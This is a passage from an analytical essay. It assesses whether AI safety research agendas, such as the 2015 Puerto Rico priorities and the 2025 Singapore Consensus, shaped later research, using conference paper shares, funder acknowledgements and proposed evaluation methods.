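The agendas' organisers can change these incentives. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), independent experts grade nine AI companies. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company publishes research on extreme risks, in areas such as interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company publishes more to get a better grade, the institute, which ran the Puerto Rico meeting, will have influenced the company's research in a way that citations wouldn't show.

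Other agendas are harder to rule out as the source of an idea because they recommend many of the same topics. A researcher who started work on scalable oversight in 2020 could have got the idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a company's agenda, or a colleague. Only the researcher could say which it was, and their answer might be unreliable.

The influence of large funders is easier to trace. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 conference papers, only about 5% of the total, and the Future of Life Institute appears in eight. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracks. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. These figures miss some links, but most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers outside the organised safety community, who are also the least likely to have attended either meeting.

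The 2015 priorities may still have had an early effect. The conference counts could not detect it because they begin in 2019 or 2020, when the institute's first grants had mostly ended. In a field that produced nine papers a year at the leading conferences, a few people who changed their plans in 2015 could have made a large difference.

### What nineteen months can show

The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the Consensus on 8 May 2025. The nineteen months from then to December 2026 are long enough to see who mentions it, which officials use it and whether funders name it in their calls for proposals, but too short to see most of the research it might have inspired. A team has to win a grant, hire people and run experiments before it can submit a paper, and a doctoral student who chose a topic in autumn 2025 will probably still be working on it in 2029.

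Conference deadlines shorten the period further. Submissions for NeurIPS 2025 closed a week after the Consensus appeared, so almost none of that year's conference papers can show its influence. The first papers that could are from ICLR and ICML 2026, which had deadlines in September 2025 and January 2026.

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 4.2% in 2024 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. Another rise of 1.9 percentage points would have brought it to 8.0% in 2026. The actual share was higher by fewer than 50 papers, a difference small enough to be chance. Growth at the same percentage rate as the year before would have brought the share to about 8.9%, and compared with that trend, the Consensus would appear to have slowed safety research. The data can't show which trend would have continued without the Consensus.

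More years of data will reduce this problem but won't solve a second one. The Consensus covers so much of technical AI safety that few topics are left to serve as Topic B. Ethics can be compared with the whole field. Within safety, the best candidates are subjects the Consensus mostly omits, such as the theory of idealised agents, and these are small and unusual.

An assessor could still set up a better test now by taking the research areas from O'Brien and colleagues' survey, recording how prominently the Consensus treats each one, and measuring how fast each was growing before May 2025. Several years later, the assessor could check whether the prominent areas had since grown faster than the others, and interview a sample of authors to explain the differences.

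The 2015 priorities show the risk of judging a research agenda too early. A review in August 2016, nineteen months after the Puerto Rico conference, would have missed Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from human feedback, which came out ten months later.
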